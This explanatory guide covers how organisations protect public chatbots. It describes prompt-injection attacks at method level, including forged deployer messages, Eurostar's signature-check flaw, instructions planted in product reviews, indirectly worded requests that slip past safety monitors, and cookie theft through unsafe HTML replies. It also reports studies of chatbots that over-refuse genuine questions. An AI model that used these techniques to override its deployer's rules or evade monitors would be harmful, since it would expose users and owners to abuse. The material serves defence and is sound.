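| A forged screenshot goes viral | 1 in 4 | £4,000 | £1,000 | 8 |

The figure of 9,600 false claims is based on an assumed rate of one for every 500 conversations, counting only claims that human staff would have turned down. The £600,000 figure is based on the assumption that the assistant pays 30,000 refunds of £20 before anyone notices.

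The viral answer is the most likely of the one-off events, but it ranks sixth by expected cost. Even if it happened every year, it would cost £20,000 a year and rise only to fifth. The order at the top is much less certain. If the chance of a break-in were 1 in 25 instead of 1 in 50, its expected cost would be £160,000 and it would rank first, and nobody can tell those two chances apart in advance. The calculation also treats a rare £4 million loss as equal to small, regular losses that average the same amount per year. The chain could absorb £96,000 a year in false claims, but some people might lose their jobs if it lost £4 million at once, so many owners would deal with the logins first regardless of the ranking.

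Suppose it is the month before an election and the owner is a political party or a ministry that pays benefits. The party's assistant looks up memberships and donations, and the ministry's looks up benefit claims. Neither assistant pays refunds, so six threats remain.

| Threat | Supermarket | Ministry | Party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in through a staff or vendor login | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Users read other people's records | 2 | 2 | 4 |
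| Planted text misleads other users | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| A ridiculous or offensive answer goes viral | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Free computing | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| A forged screenshot goes viral | 6 | 5 | 2 |

Exposure of personal data remains the top concern, because the ministry's records may show people's income and illnesses, and claimants can't switch to another provider. An embarrassing answer now ranks above planted text because opposition politicians can use it against the government. In an ordinary month, planted text would probably rank higher again, since it could send claimants to a site that steals their bank details. The ministry also has a harder time switching the tool off, especially if it has closed the phone line that the tool replaced.

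The party can switch its tool off overnight, as the Swedish Moderates did, but it may have only ten days before the election to recover from an embarrassing answer, while a supermarket has months. The party also stands to lose votes, which the table leaves out because it measures losses in pounds. The forged screenshot hardly mattered to the supermarket, but it ranks second for the party because voters may see it long before the party has searched its records and denied it. Judged by motive alone, an attack on the party's tool would look almost certain. No successful attack on a campaign chatbot has been documented in the 2026 American midterms, which suggests a lower chance, but even at one in ten most campaign managers would probably still rank the embarrassing answer first.

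## How narrow should the tool be?

If a political party's assistant has no access to donation records, nobody can talk it into revealing them. An owner can remove many threats this way before installing any filter, by limiting the tool's topics, inputs, outputs and functions, as well as who can use it and for how long.

The British government has published most of these decisions for GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about taxes, benefits, visas and other public services. The Government Digital Service, the team behind the GOV.UK website, runs it on Anthropic's Claude models. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, an October 2025 record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes a trial version that drew only on GOV.UK guidance. The team kept about 100,000 of more than 700,000 pages and left out the kinds of document likely to contain personal data. Users could type anything,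 but ordinary software rejected questions containing anything that looked like a phone number, email address or bank card number. The tool made no decisions and took no actions for anyone. Up to 2,000 people could use it for four weeks.

Limits on audience and time are easy to overlook because they have nothing to do with AI. Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes an earlier trial in which the team put the link on selected business pages and let people in from a waiting list. If someone had tricked that version into producing something awful, few people could have copied the trick before the team fixed the tool. The Swedish Moderates and Epic Games, by contrast, opened their tools to everybody at once.

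### From open chat to buttons

The loosest design is an open chat in which the system prompt tells the model to keep to its job. The model then has to judge every message, and a strict model turns away customers as well as pranksters. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 21 single-purpose assistants answered off-topic questions and how often they refused genuine ones. Each assistant's prompt set out its job and what it must refuse. The researchers asked each one 50 genuine questions in English and 3,351 factual exam questions on unrelated subjects. They also had a language model rewrite every exam question to sound like part of the assistant's own subject.

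The table gives the English results for four of the models they tested. The number in brackets is each model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Genuine questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (24B) | 73% | 99.9% | 76% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99% | 99% | 29% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99% | 80% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 70% | 4% |

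Lei and colleagues score each model by the harmonic mean of the share of genuine questions it accepts and the share of off-topic questions it refuses. Mistral gets the best English score in their main comparison, although it refused about 280 of 1,050 genuine questions. The score treats the two mistakes as roughly equal, but a kettle shop gets far more customers than pranksters, so it would surely prefer Llama's mistakes to Mistral's. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 messages are off-topic. Mistral would turn away about 263 genuine customers and refuse all 20 off-topic questions if they were asked plainly. Llama would turn away about four customers and answer six of the plain off-topic questions, or 19 if users had disguised them all.

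These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes of both kinds. But the genuine questions were unusually clear, because the researchers kept only those that three people agreed were on topic. Real customers ask vaguer questions, so a strict tool would probably wrongly refuse more of them than it did in the tests.

An owner can narrow the chat by having the model answer only from approved documents, as GOV.UK Chat does. Somebody then has to keep those documents in good order. Andrew Moorhouse, a customer-service specialist, told CX Foundation about a bank whose 15,000 internal articles were unusable in practice. The bank took 50 of its best agents off their normal work for three months to rewrite the answers from scratch.

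The model still writes its own sentences in this design, so it can get things wrong or say something rude. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76 to 90 per cent, and that many of the remaining inaccurate answers covered only part of the question. Users made 508 jailbreak attempts in two trials with about 26,000 questions, and the team says its guardrails stopped them all, though the count can include only attempts that somebody noticed. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) acknowledged that no model is immune and that the problem had already come up in internal testing.

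An organisation is much harder to embarrass through a tool that lets people type freely but replies only with text staff have already checked. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes this design for a furniture shop. Staff list the requests an honest customer might make. Software compares each message with the list, carries out the closest match if it is close enough, and sends back the result. A user can still trick the software, but only into choosing another harmless request. However, the tool also blocks any reasonable request that nobody thought to list. Olivia, the McDonald's recruitment bot, seemed to have only fixed replies, and prompt injection failed against it.

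The same researchers describe a chatbot for medicine leaflets. In some countries, the law may forbid it from saying anything that isn't in the leaflet, and even telling someone to see a doctor could count as medical advice. In their safer design, the model only finds the relevant passages and the software displays them word for word. A user could still get the model to skip a passage, such as a warning about who shouldn't take the drug. There is little reason to do this as a prank, since the user is the person most at risk, but a cropped screenshot could still embarrass the company.

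A model can also sort messages without writing any replies. *New AI-powered OneService Chatbot for easy reporting of municipal issues*, from Singapore's Ministry of National Development, describes a bot that predicts the type of problem from a resident's short description. Residents using the older app had to pick the type from a list.

The narrowest design has menus and buttons but no text box. Customers have nowhere to type a malicious prompt, but they can get only what the menu offers. Much of the American financial industry used something close to this in 2023. According to *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a report from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), many firms' bots followed decision trees or matched keywords to preset replies. Some customers ended up in what the CFPB calls "repetitive loops of unhelpful jargon".

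Buttons help honest users too. Wattenberger, in *Why Chatbots Are Not the Future*, points out that a chat box looks the same as a search box or a login form and gives no clue about what to type. Evans, in *Building AI products*, argues that a product that tries to answer anything is harder to get right and makes it harder to show people which questions to ask. Both are design opinions, not measurements, but buttons marked "track my parcel" and "talk to a person" would have served DPD's customer better than an open-ended chatbot.

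### Companies that closed the chat window

In *AI’s Next Smart Move Might Be Scrapping the Chatbot*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2025) wrote that some firms were starting to drop chatbots because they worried about liability and about losing control, as users could still get past the guardrails and take the conversation somewhere harmful or unsavoury. She thought these firms might end up with safer, more focused products, though they could be "leaving magic on the table".

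One of her examples is Character.ai, an app where people chat with characters from anime, books and films. It had roughly 20 million monthly users when it barred under-18s from open conversation in November 2025. According to Olson, the ban followed complaints that children were becoming too dependent on the chatbots and that some had suffered psychological harm. The company instead offered under-18s interactive fiction with the same characters, according to *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat* (Silberling, 2025).

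Character.ai's ban is a good example of setting a tool's scope by audience, but weak evidence that pranks drive companies away from chat. The company was worried about what its chatbots did to children and about lawsuits, and the ban did not apply to adults.

Other owners have done the opposite. In August 2025, Malaysia's government put a chatbot in a test version of MyGOV, its app for public services, and switched it off the same day. When Wong (2025) asked it ordinary questions for *MyGOV quietly shuts down AI chatbot after it starts talking nonsense*, it named the wrong ministers and described a senior civil servant as a famous Filipino actor. Wong wanted the chatbot to decline questions beyond its scope. That would have prevented some of the errors, but the chatbot also gave the wrong start dates for a new aid payment and a petrol price cut, the kind of thing the government had built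 it to explain.

The chatbot returned a year later, able to retrieve people's personal records. When SoyaCincau tested it for *MyGOV AI chatbot is back but it gets some answers wrong* (2026), it still got basic answers wrong. It seems like a mistake to give a tool access to personal records before it can answer simple questions.

### Pictures and typed names

An image generator can be narrowed in similar ways. The owner can offer fixed templates, refuse uploaded photos, leave out real people, remove the caption box, or have staff check each picture before publishing it. The owner can also replace a list of forbidden inputs with a list of permitted ones, which blocks bad inputs that nobody foresaw but also harmless ones that nobody thought to include.

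The table applies these options to a video like the Swedish Moderates', in which the party leader holds a sign showing a name the user typed.

| Change to the tool | Would it stop a sign for Adolf Hitler? | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Block-list of notorious names | Yes, but not an unlisted murderer or a new spelling | Constant upkeep, and refusals for innocent namesakes |
| Allow-list of first names, with no surnames | Yes, though "Adolf" alone might pass | Refusals for people with rare names |
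| No real people, so a party logo replaces the leader | No, but the leader no longer endorses him | A duller video |
| No typed name in the video | Yes | No personal touch in the video |
| Staff check each video before release | Yes, if they recognise the name | Wages and delay |

If the party built its allow-list from the most common Swedish names, the tool would probably refuse many immigrants and their children, and a journalist would discover this as quickly as TV4 discovered the missing filter. A list long enough to avoid this would include many names that make an awkward sign.

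Removing the typed name is the most reliable fix. Kristersson could hold a sign saying "Join us", and the user could add a friend's name in their own message when forwarding the video. The video would be slightly less fun, but the user would no longer control any of the words in it.

Staff checks suit campaigns in which the owner publishes the results, as Walkers did on its Twitter feed. At ten seconds a photo, one person could check 10,000 selfies in about 28 hours, a small expense for a campaign that features a football star. Checks suit a greeting-card generator less well, because its users expect a picture within seconds. Templates protect such a tool better. If a tool accepts no photographs and draws only the company's own characters, it is hard to use it to make sexualised images of real women and girls, as Grok's users did.

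### Limits outside the model

The owner of a tool that can act also has to decide how much authority to give it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once a model has read text from an untrusted source, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. Every message from the public is untrusted, so a strict reading would leave a public chatbot with very little to do. Their furniture chatbot shows a workable compromise. It can file a return or cancel an order, but customers could already do both on the website, so a user gains nothing by tricking it into cancelling their own order.

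This works only if the chatbot can't access anybody else's order. The researchers suggest asking for the customer's login details at the time of the action, or blocking access to other customers' data for the whole session. Blocking is probably safer because it doesn't depend on the chatbot asking. The tool call for a refund can leave out the account number, so that the server fills it in from the login and the model can't name another customer. The attackers who targeted Instagram succeeded because the equivalent check was broken.

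Caps limit the damage when a check fails. The supermarket in the earlier example had a £20 limit on each refund and faced a loss of £600,000 if that limit failed and a trick spread. It could also cap the daily total. If it normally pays 300 refunds a day, a cap of 600 payments and £12,000 would leave room for a bad day, and thieves would need at least 50 days to take £600,000. Staff would surely notice before then. But if a freezer lorry broke down and genuine claims exceeded the cap, some honest customers would have to wait for a human.

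Human approval is worthwhile only when staff have time to look. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, so an owner should probably send staff only large or unusual requests. The person approving also needs to see the order record and the customer's photo of the damaged food, because the chatbot's summary may repeat the customer's lie.

Some actions are safer with a delay. A shop can pay a suspicious refund in store credit first, because credit is easier to cancel than a bank transfer. A site can hold a password reset for a day and email the account's existing address so the real owner can object. This is annoying for someone who has lost access to that address, and they may have to prove their identity another way.

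Organisations can deal with free computing by limiting volume, without judging what counts as off-topic, because a coding program sends far more text than a shopper. The server can cap the number and length of messages in a session, but people can open new sessions, so the organisation also needs a cap on the daily bill. A customer with a complicated complaint will sometimes reach the session cap, which is a good time to pass them to a person.

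Software can also keep the customer's words away from the model that writes the reply. In another example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a customer tries to trick a car dealer's chatbot into giving a large discount. The model turns the customer's message into a database search for current offers, the system deletes the message, and the model writes its reply from the search results alone. This design would have deleted Chris Bakke's instructions before the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot could agree to anything. But the reply can't take account of anything the search left out, so a customer who asks for a quiet car with room for a wheelchair may get a plain list of cars.

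Guides to AI agents often recommend having the model write its whole plan before it reads any outside text. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a version in which software then checks the plan against fixed rules before any of it runs. The model reads a product review only after planning, so an instruction hidden in the review can't add a new step. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the method doesn't stop an attack in the user's own message, because the model reads that message before it plans. The method is therefore more useful for an assistant that reads its owner's email than for a shop's chatbot, whose most likely attacker is the person typing.

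### The cost of refusing

The best argument against narrow tools is that they fail the people they are for. Mark Sewards's chatbot was hardly better than an old scripted bot after he restricted it. A chatbot that can't help may also provoke users into abusing it, as DPD found.

GOV.UK Chat gives some evidence of how often a careful tool refuses people it should have helped. In the Government Digital Service's latest figures, it answered 88 per cent of the questions within its scope. If that rate comes from the 1,338 such questions the team reviewed in its app trial, about 160 got no answer. In the earlier trial, some users got no answer because of how they phrased their questions, so the team let the tool ask users to clarify ambiguous questions. Some people also wanted an adviser who could see their personal records, which the tool doesn't offer.

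Among users, 73 per cent found the tool useful and 64 per cent were satisfied. But the team analysed only 45 survey responses in the app trial, which would make that about 33 and 29 people. That is too few to show whether a looser tool would have pleased people more.

Many people whom a narrow tool turns away will ask a general-purpose assistant instead. The Government Digital Service says that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than the widely used assistants on questions about government, so a refusal may protect the government's reputation but leave the citizen with a worse answer. Refusing may be right when someone asks whether they qualify for a benefit, because a wrong answer from the government could cost them money, but it is harder to defend when they ask about a library's opening hours.

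An organisation can be stricter about some things than others. An off-topic answer usually costs a shop a fraction of a penny and at worst leads to a few days of jokes, so a shop can let its chatbot talk fairly freely. But a cap on refunds can prevent a serious loss and bothers very few honest customers. A political campaign would need to be strict about conversation too, since one sentence from its chatbot could hurt it just before a vote.

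Refusals also do less harm if the tool tells people where to go next. Ian Jacobs, the Opus Research analyst, told CX Foundation that a bot should be able to refuse or redirect anything outside its job, and that the product should enforce this, not just the prompt. Redirecting people works only if there is somebody to send them to. The CFPB advises banks not to make a chatbot their main customer service when it clearly can't meet customers' needs.

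Singapore's government chatbot points people to schemes and explains them, but doesn't decide who is eligible or submit applications, according to SupportGoWhere's *About Chat.Gov.SG (Beta)*. CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026) reports that the agencies behind it don't intend it to replace helplines or officers.

In July 2026 Singapore also introduced voluntary guidelines that encourage every provider to publish such limits on a plain-language "info card", which the minister compared to a medicine label. Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026) lists Google, Meta, the bank DBS and Singapore Airlines among organisations planning to refer to the guidelines. The media regulator IMDA's *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* asks deployers to show a short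 safety statement and a link to the card when someone first uses the chatbot.

A card can save honest users from asking for something the tool can't do, but it won't stop abusers, and some honest users will ignore it. According to UKAuthority's *GDS reports progress on GenAI chatbot for GOV.UK*, some people in the first GOV.UK Chat pilot underestimated or dismissed the risk of wrong answers because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

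## Which technical safeguards hold when users push?

Users can type anything into even a narrow tool, but several safeguards can help prevent a hostile message from producing a bad answer. The server can keep a trustworthy record of the conversation and limit how much anyone sends. The system prompt can set firm rules, and the model provider trains the model to rank those rules above the user's wishes. Filters can check incoming messages and outgoing replies.

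Kaya and colleagues tested several of these in their plugin study, using the kind of chatbot that small websites install. They built a sales assistant for a maker of reusable water bottles and loaded it with 35 of the company's product pages. They ran it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with three system prompts based on ones from live sites, and tried each attack ten times in every combination. One attack was meant to make the assistant write a computer program, and another to make it misuse a tool by posting a link of the attacker's choice to a company-wide Slack channel.

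They sent each attack as an ordinary user message and also hid it in a forged earlier reply from the assistant or a forged instruction from the deployer. The table shows the share of attempts that worked, averaged over the models.

| Attack | How it reached the model | Basic system prompt | Strict system prompt | Strict prompt that also forbids coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a program | Ordinary message | 10% | 0% | 0% |
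| Write a program | Forged assistant reply | 59% | 38% | 15% |
| Write a program | Forged deployer instruction | 98% | 62% | 24% |
| Misuse the Slack tool | Ordinary message | 37% | 38% | 37% |
| Misuse the Slack tool | Forged assistant reply | 48% | 67% | 71% |
| Misuse the Slack tool | Forged deployer instruction | 30% | 40% | 60% |

The rows for forged deployer instructions cover only OpenAI's five models, because the others accept just one set of deployer instructions per conversation. Kaya and colleagues summarise the rates for unauthorised tasks as 25 to 100 per cent with forgery and 0 to 25 per cent without it, though with the strictest prompt the averages with forgery fell below 25 per cent. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates matter less than the differences between the rows.

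### Who keeps the record of the conversation

Visitors could forge messages because eight of the 17 plugins, used on about 8,000 websites, accepted whatever copy of the conversation the visitor's browser sent back. An attacker can label a forged message as the deployer's, which helps the attack because the model is trained to put the deployer first.

The researchers also tested 300 live chatbots. One per cent revealed their system prompt when simply asked for it, and more than half did when sent a forged message.

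The server can fix this without AI, either by storing the conversation itself or by attaching a digital signature to each message and rejecting any message whose signature doesn't match. The maker of the most widely used plugin moved the conversation to its own servers within about two months of hearing from the researchers. Another maker replied that some customers' workflows depend on being able to edit messages, and only added a warning to its logs. Most of the rest had done nothing by the time the study came out.

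Signing messages that pass a content check helps only if the server verifies every signature. *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) describes how Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners got round the guardrails on the train operator's chatbot. The browser sent the whole conversation with every question, and each message that passed the content check received a signature, but the server verified only the signature on the latest message. Donald could therefore end the conversation with a harmless message and rewrite an earlier one, which went to the model unchecked. He got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt and the name of the model behind it.

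Pen Test Partners first reported the flaws to Eurostar in June 2025 and heard nothing for weeks. Eurostar had since outsourced its system for receiving such reports, and said it had no record of the message. At one point it suggested that the researchers were attempting blackmail. Eurostar fixed the flaws before Pen Test Partners published its findings that December.

mldangelo, a blogger who works on Promptfoo, an open-source tool for attacking language models, argued that the findings got more attention than they deserved, because getting past a guardrail matters only if it gives the user access to something. This chatbot had no tools or private data, so a user who got through could only steer a help bot with different words. City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* reports that Eurostar similarly said the chatbot was never connected to customer accounts. Donald himself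 said the bigger risk would come once the chatbot could handle personal data.

That is a fair assessment of the security risk, but it leaves out the risk of embarrassment. A user who could rewrite the earlier messages might have got the chatbot to write something awful, and Eurostar would then have had to explain a screenshot that it couldn't truthfully call a fake.

### What the wording of the system prompt can do

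About 97 per cent of the system prompts that Kaya and colleagues collected from live sites included an instruction to stay on topic. Most chatbot owners hadn't written it themselves, since 76 per cent of the prompts were small variations on a template and 31 per cent were exact copies.

The experiments suggest that firmer wording is worth the few minutes it takes. With the basic prompt, 11 of 110 ordinary messages got the water-bottle assistant to write a program, all of them on two of Google's models, while none did with the strict prompt. Forbidding coding by name also further reduced the success rate of forged messages, by more than half. But that prompt named the task the researchers used in their attacks. The improvement would probably be smaller for requests the owner hadn't thought to forbid, such as poems or medical advice.

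Stricter wording did not protect the tool, as ordinary messages got the assistant to misuse Slack in 37 or 38 per cent of attempts under all three prompts. This is probably because the researchers had tightened only the rules about the assistant's job, while the rules for using a tool sit in a separate block of text. When they had a language model rewrite the tool's instructions, with rules such as using only the channel the owner had chosen, attacks succeeded 40 to 75 per cent less often. If that reduction applied evenly, ordinary messages would still have worked in about 9 to 22 per cent of attempts. It would be safer to have the server fill in the channel, so that the model cannot choose where the message goes.

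Repeating the instructions can also help. In the off-topic tests by Lei and colleagues, the 20 downloadable models missed about 12 per cent of plain off-topic questions on average and 71 per cent of disguised ones. Reminding Llama-3.3 of its system prompt improved its result by 41 per cent, though it had more room to improve than most because it had refused fewer off-topic questions than the other large models.

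### How well models rank instructions

How well a system prompt holds depends on how consistently the model follows it over the user's message. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) measured this in 32 model configurations, using 2,323 tests in which two instructions conflict. Some tests used rules that a shop might give its chatbot, such as avoiding a topic or not mentioning competitors. In others, the conflicting instruction came from text that a tool had returned.

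When users pushed against the deployer's rules, models kept to the rules 84.6 per cent of the time on average. When text from a tool conflicted with the user's request, they kept to the request only 69.6 per cent of the time. Overall scores ranged from 32.9 to 97.8 per cent, so a deployer's choice of model may matter more than anything in the prompt. Stricter wording helped some models and not others. Under pressure from users, models did worst at respecting limits on which tools they could call, which fits the Slack result. The researchers work for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security, but they also found that some models did very well without its help.

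Some models barely rank instructions by who gave them. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared eight models and found that some tended to follow the deployer and others the user, while for the rest it made no difference who had given the instruction. The conflicts concerned formatting and style, so the pattern may not hold for rules about refunds. Still, an owner who picks a small, cheap model should test whose instructions it follows before relying on the system prompt.

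The ranking also has to hold against instructions planted in other text, such as a customer's review. Kaya and colleagues wrote a review of a water bottle that told the assistant to look up a rival brand and show the results to shoppers. It worked in about 40 per cent of attempts when the software added the review to the end of the system prompt, as some plugins do. The rate fell to 13 per cent when the software labelled the review as coming from a tool, and was still between 6 and 9 per cent when a strict prompt was added.

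Their other defence removes the reviews before they reach the chatbot. A language model uses the structure of each web page to mark the parts that hold comments, usernames and ratings, so that the owner can leave them out. In a small test on 30 pages from ten shops, it found the right parts with one false alarm, at about five US cents a page. The academics who reviewed the paper noted that nobody yet knows how well either defence would hold up against attackers who adapt. Removing the reviews also means that shoppers can no longer ask the chatbot what other customers thought.

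Planted instructions are still rare on the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses that confirmed about 12,000 instances, only 220 of them from visitors' comments and similar posts. The true number is higher, because the search looked for known phrases. In tests of 13 models on such pages, small models followed the instructions in up to 8 per cent of trials when they received plain text, and in 0.2 to 1.1 per cent when the software kept the page's structure. Most plugins' scrapers remove that structure.

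### Filters on what users type

The oldest kind of filter blocks known phrases. David C advises against relying on one, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. Kaya and colleagues found that the best-known opening for an attack, which tells the model to forget its instructions, was the least effective of the wordings they compared, probably because providers have trained their models to resist it. A blocklist would therefore mainly catch the attacks least likely to work.

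Most newer filters are models that score each message for signs of abuse, and the server blocks or flags any message that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also more legitimate messages, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate.

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models at thresholds that wrongly flagged no more than 5 per cent of harmless items. The team's own filter, built at the AI company Reflection, caught 78.6 per cent of harmful requests and 93.2 per cent of harmful replies. The next best caught about 66 per cent of each. The team also made the benchmark and trained the filter on the same safety policy, so the filter's lead is probably smaller elsewhere. It looks for 14 kinds of serious harm, such as chemical weapons and threats to children, and these don't cover a poem that calls a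 parcel firm useless.

Filters may also fail on the same messages as the model they protect. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote each of 647 harmful requests in three ways, from blunt to indirect, without changing what the person wanted. The model Gemma 4 answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the filter Llama Guard 3 flagged 94 per cent of the blunt versions but 15 per cent of the indirect ones. Softer wording got 344 requests past the model, and the best of the four text filters missed 153 of them.

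A filter that catches most of a test set may add little protection if the model would have refused those requests anyway. Training one filter on all three wordings raised its detection rate from 24 to 89 per cent on requests that the model would answer. An owner who buys a filter could reasonably ask the seller to measure this rate using the owner's model.

A filter can wrongly flag a harmless question because it contains an alarming word, as when a bank's customer asks how money laundering checks work. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes a filter trained for its own field that wrongly flagged one of 238 harmless questions (0.4 per cent), while a model without that training flagged 85. The trained filter also missed fewer real violations. With so few questions, its true false-alarm rate could be above 2 per cent.

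Organisations need their own filters for off-topic requests, because general products aren't designed for any particular business. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that combines Amazon's standard filter with custom ones, which block requests for unauthorised products and questions about internal processes. The developers tested the input filters on thousands of attacks and ordinary messages. The system also blocks every message that isn't in English, which stops attackers from using other languages to disguise an attack but also excludes customers who write in those languages.

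### Counting the honest users a filter blocks

Even when a filter tests well, most of the conversations it flags can be honest, because most users are honest. Suppose a shop's chatbot has 100,000 conversations and 0.1 per cent of them, or 100, are abusive. A filter that catches 95 per cent of abusive conversations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones would flag 95 abusive conversations and 999 honest ones.

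It stops 95 abusers. But 99,900 conversations are honest, and 1 per cent of those is 999. The shop has blocked 1,094 people, and only 95 of them, about 9 per cent, deserved it. In general, if p is the share of abusive conversations, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of blocks that are right is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Because p is so small, the share depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, f. Perfect detection would raise the share only from 8.7 to 9.1 per cent, while cutting f to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 49 per cent.

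The shop could also run a second check on the conversations the filter flags, perhaps with a slower model that reads the whole exchange. The table's figures are based on the assumption that this check lets one in ten abusers through. How much it helps depends on how many honest users it clears.

| Set-up | Abusers blocked | Honest users blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
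| One filter | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| A second check clears 90% of the honest users | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| A second check clears 50% of the honest users | 86 | 500 | 15% |
| One filter, but 2% of conversations are abusive | 1,900 | 980 | 66% |

Results for two similar filters would probably be closer to the 50 per cent row, because the same alarming word would set off both. A check that uses other information, such as whether the customer has a real order, should clear more of the honest users.

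The last row shows what happens when abuse becomes more common. The share of abuse varies a lot between tools. At GOV.UK Chat, jailbreak attempts made up nearly 2 per cent of questions in the trials. A shop's rate would normally be lower, but it could jump for a few days after somebody posts a trick that works. An owner could run a strict filter on those days and a looser one the rest of the time.

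Owners can also reduce the harm of a false alarm by leaving the chat open and having the chatbot reply that it only helps with orders and products. If nine in ten of the 999 honest users then rephrase their question and get an answer, about 100 give up. Abusers can also try again, so this suits silly requests better than attempts to get a refund. When someone may be abusing refunds, the server could switch off the refund tool for the rest of the conversation and pass the customer to staff. Reading all 1,094 flagged conversations would take about 36 hours at two minutes each.

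Ovalle and colleagues similarly intend their filter to choose logged conversations for people to review. At its 5 per cent setting, it would flag about 5,000 honest conversations in this example along with 79 abusive ones. That would be far too many false alarms for blocking customers, but it might be tolerable for deciding which conversations staff read first.

### Checking the reply

A reply is often easier to judge than the request that led to it. Ovalle and colleagues' filter caught a much larger share of harmful replies than of harmful requests, though not every filter they tested did. One possible reason is that a useful answer has to spell out what an indirect question only hints at. A check on the reply also works regardless of how the user tricked the model. For example, a word filter can block swearing without recognising the story that made the model swear.

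Other checks need no AI. Software can remove any link that doesn't lead to the company's own site, or hold back a reply that mentions a discount larger than the shop offers. The owner has to make sure such checks are running, as Gap's vendor Sierra found when somebody set them up wrongly.

A chatbot's reply can also be dangerous to the browser that displays it. Eurostar's chatbot wrote its replies in HTML, the code that web pages are made of, and the chat window displayed them without removing unsafe code, so Donald could make the chatbot put his own code on the page. He showed this only in his own window, so the demonstrated harm was small, but mldangelo, who dismissed most of the findings, agreed that this was a real bug. It could have been serious if the site had shown the same conversation to someone else. Eurostar's server accepted made-up conversation numbers, which might have allowed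 that, but Donald didn't test it.

Lenovo's support chatbot, Lena, had a worse version of the problem. OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025) records that researchers could steal session cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in, by combining prompt injection with unsafe display of the chatbot's reply. Lenovo fixed the flaw. The long-standing rule against running strangers' text as code also applies to text from a model that strangers can steer.

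### Limits on volume

Users can keep trying until something works. Suppose an attack succeeds once in 20 independent tries on average. A user has a 23 per cent chance of succeeding within five tries and a 64 per cent chance within 20, and will almost certainly succeed within 100. Limiting the number of messages therefore makes a successful attack less likely, as well as preventing a large computing bill, although people can get round the limit by opening new sessions.

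If a site's only spending cap is on total use, one heavy user can shut down the tool for everyone, so each visitor needs a limit as well. Kaya and colleagues found 37 websites where the chatbot was visible but didn't work, and at 13 of them the owner's OpenAI account had run out of quota. They don't say whether honest visitors or freeloaders had used it up.

These safeguards work only if messages pass through the owner's server. One plugin, used on more than 130 sites, connected to OpenAI directly from the visitor's browser, which exposed the owner's billing key. Anyone who copied the key could use the account directly and bypass every limit the owner had set.

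### Whether layers can make up for a model that users can fool

None of these safeguards stops every attack. On Schneier on Security, Schneier and Raghavan conclude that nobody can prevent all prompt injection with today's models, so they would train a drive-through system narrowly on ordering food and have it pass everything else to a manager. David C compares the model to a deputy who has real authority but is easily confused, and warns owners to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. According to the software company Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails*, a filter is usually a smaller model than the one it protects, so an attacker can hide a request in a puzzle that only the larger model can solve. A filter as capable as the main model would make every message slower and more expensive.

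The usual reply is that several imperfect layers together stop most attacks and limit the damage from the rest, so an owner doesn't need perfection. David C largely agrees, and advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks. The plugin experiments also support this, since combining a strict prompt with a server that kept its own record reduced unauthorised coding on OpenAI's models from 98 per cent of attempts to none. Most people who misuse a shop's chatbot are bored or looking for a bargain, and many would give up well before finding a wording that still works.

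But layers add less protection than they would if each failed independently. Two filters that each missed 20 per cent of attacks independently would together miss only 4 per cent. Karne tested 21 pairs of filters, and 15 of them missed the same requests more often than independence would predict. The best pair cut misses from 153 to 108 of the 344 softly worded requests, but it raised more false alarms. The best single filter did nearly as well when Karne let it raise as many false alarms as the pair.

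*CivicShield* (2026), a layered defence for government chatbots, shows a similar pattern. It detected 72.9 per cent of 716 attacks. One layer was the only one to catch 43.6 per cent of them, while the equivalent figure for each of the other layers with published figures was at most 1.1 per cent. Detection rates were 5 to 23 percentage points higher on tests the developers wrote than on outside tests, so a vendor's own figures deserve a similar discount.

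An organisation with money for one more safeguard would therefore probably do better to add one that works differently from the rest than to buy a second filter. A softly worded request can get past both a model and a filter because both depend on the wording. The wording has no effect on a server that keeps its own record of the conversation, or on a payment system that blocks any refund above the purchase price.

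## How should the tool be tested before launch and watched afterwards?

Sierra said Gap's chatbot failed because somebody had set up its guardrails wrongly. A few hours of deliberately attacking the finished chatbot would probably have exposed the mistake. Security specialists call this red-teaming, and organisations do it to find their own systems' failures before others do.

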